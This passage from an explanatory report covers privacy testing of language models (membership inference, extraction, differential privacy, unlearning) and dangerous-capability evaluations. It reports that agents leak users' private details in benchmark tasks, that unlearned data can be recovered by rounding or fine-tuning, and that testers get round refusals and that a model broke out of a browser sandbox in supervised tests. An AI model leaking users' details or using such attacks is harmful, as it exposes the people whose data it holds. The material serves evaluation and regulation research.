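| Slightly higher scores for all members | 0.69 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

If the training data covered a million people, the first test would expose about 10,000 of them with hardly any false alarms, while the second would expose about 200. The first test nevertheless looks almost useless by AUC, so a privacy requirement should limit the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

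Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 records that their test rated most likely to be members of the training data, and 713 were. Half the candidates were members, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500. Members may be much rarer in practice. If only one in every hundred candidates were a member and the error rates stayed the same, about 2.4% of the records the test flagged would be members.

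None of the 713 records was easy to extract. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the most exposed one, so *q* was about 1 in 100,000 by the earlier formula. The researchers found no correlation between exposure to extraction and exposure to membership inference. A developer therefore can't use low extraction risk to show that membership is hidden, or vice versa.

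These models were much smaller than frontier models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026) applies membership tests to OLMo 2, whose developer has published its training recipe. It compares four levels of help for the tester, from no reference model to a model trained exactly like the target but without the documents in question. No real attacker has such an exact counterpart. A developer could make one, but for a frontier model it might have to pay for much of the training run again.

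### Proving that a developer used someone's data

People outside a company usually can't train reference models, so researchers have often compared older texts that a model probably trained on with texts published after its training data ended. Several such studies reported an AUC of about 0.8. But a test can distinguish articles from 2022 and 2025 by the politicians they mention, without detecting whether the model trained on them. According to Hayes and colleagues, the same methods often do barely better than guessing when the training and non-training texts come from the same source.

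*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr, 2024) argues that the false positive rate of such a test can't be reliably estimated. Suppose a novelist claims that a test flagged her book as training data and that the test has a false positive rate of only 1%. To support that figure, she needs to know how her book would score on the same model trained without it, and she has no such model. Newer novels by other people are a poor substitute because they may be easier or harder to predict than hers, even for a model trained on none of them.

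She could create a sound control for her next book by writing 1,000 versions of an unimportant sentence, publishing one chosen at random and keeping the other 999 private. A later model that wasn't trained on the published version would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it the highest probability, so that result would be evidence that the sentence was in the training data. The random choice has to be made before publication, so the method can't be applied to books that are already out. It also needs token probabilities, and it may fail if the sentence appeared only once in the training data. A developer could similarly add invented phone numbers to the training data and report how many a tester recovers, though real numbers might be easier or harder to memorise.

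### When a model counts as anonymous

European privacy law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous information. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it depends on the model. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data directly from it and the chance of obtaining that data through queries must both be "insignificant" for any person in the training data. Regulators must consider any means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

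The GDPR continues to apply to a model that fails this test, but failing doesn't automatically make the model illegal. The company needs a legal basis for processing the data and has to respect people's rights over it.

The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant". It cites the 2016 *Breyer* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice regarded a risk as insignificant if identifying someone would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. A regulator could therefore start by estimating how many attempts an attacker might reasonably make against one person. If the chance that any attempt succeeds must stay below 1%, the formula gives these limits.

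| Attempts the attacker might make | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | about 1 in 100 million |

The 1% is only an illustration. In their 2024 paper on extraction, Hayes and colleagues recommend no threshold, because a risk that is acceptable for generic phrases may not be acceptable for personal data. They suggest that a company could cap each user's number of queries, though an attacker might get around the cap by using many accounts.

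All these limits are much stricter than the 0.1% that Cooper and colleagues used for books. They set their threshold high so that they could be sure a passage was memorised. A record with an extraction probability just below 0.1% would count as "not extracted" in their study, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting it.

The words "for any person" also mean that an average is not enough, because a model with an average of 0.6% can still have memorised an entire book. Even a 1% limit for each person might be too high for a large model. If its training data covered ten million people and someone tried to extract data about all of them, about 100,000 would have their data exposed. That would take 100 billion attempts in the middle row of the table, which might well be a disproportionate effort, so a regulator would have to decide whether to limit the total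 number of people exposed as well.

A limit of 1 in a million is hard to check from outside. For a single record and prompt, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the model meets the limit. With access to the token probabilities, the tester could calculate *q* in one pass. A regulator who wants a limit this strict therefore needs the developer to provide that access.

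The EDPB expects regulators to consider both direct access to the model and what users can obtain. It notes that output controls may make leaks through queries less likely without reducing the risk of direct extraction, so a filter that blocks phone numbers wouldn't be enough to make the model anonymous. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use. They should also consider how the company trained the model, including whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and who tested it, when and how.

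### Successful and failed extraction as evidence

A German court has treated recovered text as proof of what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the court largely agreed. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court counted both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its answers as copies under copyright law. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending.

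This was a copyright ruling, and the court dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. The ruling doesn't decide when a model contains personal data. But the court and the EDPB both accept that information can remain in a model's weights even if nobody can read it there directly, and both treat extracting it as relevant evidence.

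Ahmed and colleagues note that in the first two American judgments on training and copyright, neither group of authors showed that the models could produce substantial copies of their books. One of the cases was *Kadrey v. Meta*, and the results for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* suggest that he would have struggled to find such evidence. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which includes the book, so these results don't show that it was left out of the training data.

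A successful extraction with a sound control proves that the data can leak, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that they can't. The standard completion test is particularly likely to miss memorised text in chatbots, because they tend to answer a prompt rather than continue it. In 2023 researchers got an earlier version of ChatGPT to output training data by giving it a very repetitive request unrelated to the data. Someone who had used only the completion test could have concluded that the data were safe.

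The EDPB likewise treats good test results as evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the company tried. A songwriter who sues for copyright infringement needs only a few clear successes at extracting their work, but a company that claims its model is anonymous bears the burden of proving that every reasonably likely method would fail for every person in the training data. If a regulator can't confirm that the company's measures work, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A company that trained a general-purpose model on much of the public internet would probably find it easier to accept that the GDPR applies than to prove that it doesn't.

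## Guaranteeing a privacy limit, deleting data and handling users' information

When testers fail to extract someone's data from a model, a better attack might still succeed. Differential privacy limits in advance how much one unit of training data can change the model. The limit is mathematically proven and covers every attack on that unit, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### What epsilon and delta mean

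Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset *D*, and *D′* is the same dataset without one unit, such as one document. *M* is the training procedure, which involves random choices and could produce many different models from the same data. *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that complete Anna's phone number correctly. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*,

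Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one unit can multiply the chance of any result, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. If there were a 0.1% chance of getting a model that knew Anna's number without her document, then with ε = 2 and a negligible δ the chance with her document would be at most 0.74%.

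The same calculation limits membership inference. An attacker's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The 99.97% figure comes from applying the definition with the datasets swapped. An attack on such a model may well fail, but the proof no longer gives useful assurance that it will.

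The American standards agency NIST has published a guide to such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais (2023) advised that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They noted that many organisations use values up to 20, and that experiments at the higher end haven't always found meaningful privacy. They also warned that δ should be far smaller than 1/*n* for a dataset of *n* people, because a procedure that picked one person at random and published their whole record would satisfy the definition if δ were above 1/*n*.

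NIST finalised the guide in March 2025. It presents the guide as help with judging claims and doesn't set one pass mark for every use. "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final version, told NIST's news service.

Even a very small ε leaves some privacy complaints unresolved. Near and Darais point out that differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions about a person from general patterns. A model could still guess an employee's email address from the pattern her company uses.

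### Training with clipping and noise

In ordinary training, a program computes a gradient for each example in a batch, meaning the small changes to the weights that would help the model predict that example. It then averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the weights. The usual private method, DP-SGD, also clips each gradient, scaling it down if it is longer than a fixed limit, and adds random noise in proportion to that limit before updating the weights.

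Clipping is necessary because nobody can calculate in advance how much an unusual example might affect a large model. The noise then hides whether any one example was in the batch. Patterns that thousands of examples share are still visible through the noise, so the model can learn grammar without learning Anna's number.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that the guarantee still holds whatever people do with the finished weights. An attacker who makes a million attempts therefore faces the same limit as one who makes ten, which is a great advantage over extraction tests. The paper also argues that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, while most commercial services expose only the model's outputs. Developers of those services may be using more protection than they need, but a developer that publishes its weights, or might have them stolen, does need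 that protection.

### VaultGemma and the cost of privacy

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words.

A dataset of 13 trillion tokens contains about 13 billion such sequences, so VaultGemma's δ is slightly above 1/*n*. By itself, that figure wouldn't rule out a procedure that published one sequence at random. Google's procedure doesn't do this, but a regulator would have to examine the procedure as well as the two numbers to know that.

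Google ran the usual extraction test on a model it had trained with differential privacy, using about a million samples from the training data, and found no exact or near copies. The Gemma models it trained without differential privacy had all memorised a detectable amount. Differential privacy also lowered the model's scores on ordinary tests.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
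|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. But the large fall in general knowledge makes sense, because an obscure public fact and a private detail both appear in only a few sequences, and DP-SGD does not distinguish between them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct factual claims in the models' writing. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 50.4%.

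Private training also takes a lot of computing because it needs very large batches to reduce the damage from the noise. Each of VaultGemma's 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, for a total of some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the dataset. Training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, by the rule of six operations per weight for each token. That is half the figure that AI21 Labs disclosed for a model that seems to be about eighty times larger.

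No one appears to have released a larger language model with this kind of guarantee for all its training data. Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used VaultGemma to show that the method works at production scale. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has also used that software internally to fine-tune models with several billion weights.

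Rule-makers could probably ask for differential privacy soonest in fine-tuning, because the datasets are smaller and often more sensitive. A hospital, for example, could use it when fine-tuning a model on its patients' notes. But Sinha and colleagues warn that calling the resulting model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model memorised in pre-training.

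### One person in many sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, but privacy law protects people, who may appear in many sequences. If one sequence can multiply the chance of a result by up to e², *k* sequences can multiply it by up to e²ᵏ. Someone who appears in four sequences therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 8, the last row of the first table, and someone who appears in ten has ε = 20. These are worst-case limits, and a calculation for the exact noise used might give lower ones. Even so, a guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence gives little assurance to a person named in fifty news reports.

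The same problem can affect a single document, because Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counts each copy of a sequence as a separate unit. By the simple rule, a passage with seven copies has an ε of 14.

Near and Darais recommend making the person the unit by default, and consider the choice of unit more important in many ways than ε. A company can do this by capping how many records each user contributes and adding enough noise to hide that many. This would work for chatbot conversations, since the company knows which account wrote each one. It is much harder for text from the web. Near and Darais give the example of an email in which one person describes another, which leaves it unclear whose privacy a release would violate. Nobody could cap the number of times each person appears in 13 trillion tokens without first identifying everyone in them.

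### Auditing a claimed epsilon

A proof applies only if the software does what the proof assumes. *JAX-Privacy* explains that the parts of a private training program have to fit together closely, and that existing training software often keeps them separate, which makes errors harder to find. An auditor can test the result by planting invented records, called canaries. The developer trains on a random half of them, and the auditor tries to work out which half it was. The rates give a lower limit on the true epsilon:

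ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate)

If the auditor detected 5% of the included canaries and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, the formula would give ln 50, or about 3.9, and a claim of ε = 2 would look false. But with only 1,000 canaries in each group, 0.1% is a single false alarm. After allowing for sampling error in both rates, the auditor could defend a lower limit on ε of only about 2.1.

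Such audits can catch mistakes. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr et al., 2022) examined an open-source program whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21, and showed that the real value was at least 2.79. But an audit can't confirm a claimed ε, because a stronger attack might have shown that the real value was higher. Before accepting a claim that ε = 2, an assessor needs to check the proof and the code, and use the canaries to look for bugs.

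Leak tests can't replace the proof either. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with clipping alone to models trained with clipping and noise, because clipping may reduce memorisation by itself. A model trained with clipping alone might do well in an extraction test even though it has no epsilon.

No leading developer appears to publish an epsilon for the training of its flagship model. Google publishes one for VaultGemma but not for Gemini. Ordinary training doesn't add the kind of noise needed to guarantee a privacy limit, so there is usually no epsilon to publish. A law that required ε ≤ 2 for everything a frontier model learns would currently amount to a ban on frontier models. A rule that applied only to fine-tuning on users' conversations, and set the limit per account, would be much more realistic.

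### Testing whether a model has forgotten

A company can't delete one person's data from a model as it would delete a row from a database, because it can't find the weights that hold that data. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked 12 experts about AI and privacy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes among the risks they listed that data may be hard to remove from an AI system once collected.

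The most reliable way to delete data from a model is to retrain it without that data, but this is far too expensive to do for every request. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning methods, which adjust the existing weights. They consider a method successful if nobody can distinguish the adjusted model from one retrained without the data.

Maini and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, *TOFU*. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. They then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compared it statistically with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. None of the methods worked well. Invented authors are useful because the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and fine-tuning a second model takes little compute. A tester checking whether a frontier model has forgotten some of its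 pre-training data would usually have no retrained model to compare it with.

A pass in this test can also be misleading. Forgetting 1% of the authors means forgetting only two people and 40 answers, and a statistical test on so few answers may find "no significant difference" even when there is a real one.

Apparently forgotten information can also return. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of rounding an unlearned model's weights, which people routinely do to save memory and run models on cheaper machines. Models unlearned with methods designed to keep them useful retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards, probably because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes.

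In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts. Deeb and Roger also found that tests with facts from a recent fine-tuning stage, as in *TOFU*, can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from pre-training.

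Both attacks require some control over the weights, so they matter most for models anyone can download. A user of a hosted chatbot can't round its weights. But a company that claims to have erased something from the model itself should expect an assessor to try both attacks. Newer unlearning methods would have to pass the same tests before anyone relied on them.

A rule also has to specify whether the company must remove a document or the information in it. Suppose a man asks a company to delete an article about his bankruptcy, but two other newspapers also reported it. A model retrained without the article would still contain the information from the other reports. It would meet the standard researchers use, but the man would reasonably feel that nothing had changed. A filter that blocks answers about him might help him more, although the information would remain in the weights.

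Differential privacy can reduce how much a company needs to unlearn. If ε is low for all of one person's data combined, the trained model is already close to one trained without that data. VaultGemma's guarantee ensures this only for people who appear in very few training sequences.

### Telling the wrong person

None of these methods protects what people type into a finished model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small, a very small model, after fine-tuning it with differential privacy at ε values of 2, 4 and 8. The researchers tried to match each of 1,500 new prompts to the numbers it produced inside the model, and succeeded every time at every ε. This is expected, because the guarantee covers only the training data.

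An assistant with access to someone's messages also has to decide what to pass on. The user wants it to share some things, so secrecy is the wrong standard. Researchers usually rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor can normally send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer would be a violation.

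*PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) turned 493 sensitive situations into tasks for an AI agent. For example, the agent might have to read a user's calendar and messages and then write to a colleague. The researchers checked whether its final message contained anything the colleague shouldn't learn. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%. The models did better when asked whether sharing the information would be appropriate, so a questionnaire would have made them look safer than they were.

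*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tests assistants that remember their users. Each invented user has more than 100 personal details, and the model is given tasks in which some details are necessary to share and others are inappropriate. For example, an application for financial help might need the user's income but not her medical history. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld.

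GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of private details after one task and 9.6% after 40. The figure reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, as the model leaked different details on different runs. A developer could therefore report 0.1% or 25.1% for the same model, so a requirement has to fix the number of tasks and runs. It also has to set a minimum for how many of the necessary details a model must pass on, because models that leaked fewer details often did worse on the tasks.

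Testers can use invented profiles to avoid exposing anyone's real secrets, a difficulty that GAO's experts identified in auditing AI models. But someone still has to decide which details are inappropriate to share, and people disagree. One user might want her assistant to mention her pregnancy when it books a flight, while another would be angry if it did. Testers can ask several people to label each case and keep only those on which nearly all the labellers agree. This makes the score fairer, but it excludes the disputed cases, where an assistant most needs good judgement.

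*AgentDAM* (2025) is closer to ordinary use. It sends agents to working copies of shopping, forum and software sites and checks whether they enter private details that the task doesn't need. An assessor could run a test like this on a commercial assistant without access to its weights, because the leaks appear in what the agent writes.

### What only records can show

Other demands concern the company's conduct, and no test of the model can show whether the company meets them. A developer could train identical models on the same conversations with or without the users' consent. A chatbot also gives the same answers whether its developer deletes conversations after 30 days or keeps them for ten years.

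GAO's experts listed several privacy risks, including using data for a new purpose and giving people no notice or control. In their example, an organisation collects health data for patient care and then uses it to train AI for something else. To check for this, an inspector needs the consent form, the record of what the organisation collected, and a list of the data used in each training run.

Suppose a company promises not to train on conversations from users who have opted out. An inspector could draw 300 such conversations at random and look for them in the training files. If more than 1% of opted-out conversations were in those files, the chance of finding none would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector would need to select the conversations herself from the company's full records, because the company could easily prepare 300 that it had kept out of training. She could also open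 test accounts, opt out, type in unique invented sentences and later search the company's files for them.

Retention needs a similar check that covers backups and copies held by contractors. A company's promise to delete data should also list its exceptions. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. A user who had pressed "delete" could not have learned from the chatbot that OpenAI still had the conversation.

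GAO's experts also complained of a lack of performance metrics for AI privacy. Without them, organisations may be unable to tell whether their protections work. GAO found that guidance from the White House budget office only partly addressed this, and LawAI lists metrics among the topics where GAO recommended further guidance or information sharing. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI guidance falls short on privacy, watchdog says* reports that the budget office did not respond when GAO asked about the gaps. The guidance is for federal agencies, but GAO had asked the experts about private organisations too.

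The missing metrics would not be hard to define, at least for consent and retention. A company could count the opted-out conversations found in its training files, the records it has kept past their deletion date, and the days it takes to complete a deletion request. Regulators could require companies to report these three figures now and have an inspector check them against a sample of the records.

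## Testing for dangerous capabilities against a threshold

Nobody can safely count the biological attacks or break-ins that a new model would make possible, so developers test for abilities that an attacker would need. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's framework calls for stronger safeguards. These tests are less direct than a privacy check, in which an inspector can count the opted-out conversations in a company's training files.

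The tester describes the harm and who would cause it, chooses tasks that represent the hardest parts of causing it, and sets a threshold. The tester then tries to get the model's best performance on those tasks, compares it with what people can do, and decides whether the model meets the threshold. Every step involves a judgement that isn't a measurement.

### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

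Testers begin with a threat model, which describes how someone could use AI to do severe damage. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an older post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why the type of attacker matters. If testers fear an inexperienced attacker, they should use prompts that a beginner would write, possibly taken from recorded conversations with real beginners. If they fear a well-funded group, they should put more work into getting the model to perform well.

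OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three feared cyber catastrophes: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. The company also has three biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but it shares the details only with selected outsiders because publishing them could help an attacker. Nobody has good data on how often people would attempt any of these attacks with a model's help, so the choice of scenarios depends on expert opinion.

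*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three ways to turn a scenario into a test. The easiest is to show that a new model is weaker on relevant benchmarks than an older one already judged safe, but this doesn't work for the most capable model yet. A bottleneck test checks whether the model has a skill that experts believe most attackers lack. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of much of the attack, some with the model and some without it.

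OpenAI bases its main biology tests on the hypothesis that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed. If that is wrong, a model could do badly on these tests and still be dangerous, or do well without helping anyone.

The tasks must also be safe, so they often don't closely resemble the feared harm. To look for signs that Astra could help design new pathogens, OpenAI asked it to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve, and acknowledged that this was not directly relevant to the threat. AISI wants testers to confirm with experts that such substitute tasks are appropriate, which is sensible, although nobody can check them against the real attack.

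### One threshold in three wordings

METR compared the companies' biological thresholds in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the wording METR quoted with a threshold called CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on the new framework, gives the full text of CB-1. These thresholds are the levels at which each company worries about people with modest skills or resources.

| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, CB-1 | Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" |
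|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model does | Gives "meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios |
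| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not specified in the definition | A world without generative AI |
| A result that would probably cross it | Novices with the model complete far more of a realistic workflow than novices without it | The same, plus evidence that the model helps with obtaining and using the weapon | An estimate of extra harm that combines the number of attempts, their success rate and the damage |

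Google DeepMind's version could give a different answer from the other two. If 100 groups attempted an attack and a model raised each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%, there would be one extra successful attack on average. That might well count as severe harm, although most people wouldn't say the model had significantly helped any one group. The calculation needs an estimate of how many groups would try, which no test of a model can provide.

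OpenAI's comparison with 2021 closes a loophole. If a company compared each new model only with existing tools, including last year's model, every release might add a little capability without any of them crossing the threshold. But testers can't give people the internet of 2021, so they have to use something similar, such as today's internet with AI tools blocked.

None of the three definitions contains a number. The numbers are in the tests, and the companies can change those without touching the definition.

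### Drawing out the model's best performance

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best possible performance. They can improve the prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks, or get round its refusals. AISI warns that a tester who refines the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring can make a model look more capable than it is, so the institute keeps practice tasks separate from scored ones.

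The token budget can also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. A developer whose threshold was solving all six tasks could therefore have determined whether the model crossed it by choosing the budget.

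Testers never know whether they have found the most a model can do. OpenAI describes its own results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal more. Somebody has to decide when more testing isn't worthwhile, and a company eager to release a model has a reason to stop early.

### Comparing the model with people

For a High rating in biology, OpenAI compares Astra's scores with "indicative thresholds" based on the performance of human experts.

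| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31%, based on 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%, based on 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80%, based on the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4%, based on 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

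OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted this way, and only two otherwise. Three of the thresholds are set at the experts' 80th percentile, although a patient novice might get a lot of help from a model that only matched the average expert.

OpenAI decided, based on the three results, to treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and said that laboratory studies with real people might eventually change that decision. Another company could have looked at the same table and required all four results before doing the same.

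OpenAI had even less evidence to guide it at the higher Critical level, where the concern is that a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. It used four tests in which the model predicts the results of biological experiments. OpenAI said it was "difficult" to set thresholds for three of them, and it did so after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. When predicting how mutations change a protein, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 (a perfect score is 1). OpenAI therefore didn't rate Astra as Critical in biology, but it expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more.

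### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had not shown that Astra was that capable, but it paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security controls, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

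OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The best evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. The system card describes an attack on a widely used web browser, in which Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them to run commands outside the browser's protective sandbox. This took 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

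A working attack through an unknown flaw is very good evidence of ability, since the model can't have memorised it. But, as with the Hugging Face hack, someone still had to decide whether the targets were numerous and well defended enough to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two teams used different targets, so both accounts can be accurate. A company determined to avoid the Critical rating could have used Irregular's results to argue against it, and OpenAI deserves some credit for not doing so.

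The two announcements required different kinds of evidence. As with extraction, one valid success can show that a capability is present, but failures alone can't rule it out, because testers can try only some of the possible prompts, tools and budgets.

Testers can sometimes get round this with an easier task. If every serious biological attack requires a certain laboratory skill, and a model can't help with that skill despite a thorough attempt at elicitation, the testers have good grounds to rule out the attack. This works well while models are weak, but a model that passes the easier test may or may not be able to do the harder task. Frontier models are now often in this position. *Section 2*, notes by the same third party on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had reached the top of many of the company's concrete evaluations.

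A developer in that position has to decide which mistake would be worse. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much damage as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. The developer should then add safeguards whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above about 1%. This is the reasoning behind a precautionary designation. The case for precaution is weaker when the safeguards are more burdensome, as they are at OpenAI's Critical level, where they apply during development as well as after release.

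### Anthropic's biological findings

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. The company said in its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons.

Anthropic's 2026 framework has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted users, had reached CB-1 because the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, which would require the model to do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 and also treated the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

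Anthropic holds its view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Under the rule it used for Opus 4, that uncertainty might have been enough to treat the model as CB-2. Anthropic could reasonably reply that some uncertainty always remains, and that a threshold any doubt could trigger would be useless. But then a framework should specify how much doubt is too much. It could, for example, require CB-2 safeguards if a panel of experts sees more than a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold.

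MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion depended on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Such sessions probably reveal more than a multiple-choice test, though another panel might have asked better questions.

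gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring these abilities biases decisions towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels. The bias exists only where the company waits for proof of danger. When a company has to treat a threshold as crossed until it can show otherwise, poor measurement has the opposite effect and produces unnecessary safeguards. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because OpenAI's framework didn't settle which rule applied.

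### A simulated network attack

AISI's best-known cyber test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and requires the model to explore the network, steal passwords and move from one machine to another. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

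AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten runs leave a wide range of possible success rates. If the runs are independent, the lower end of the 95% interval for three successes is the success rate at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would.

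| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |

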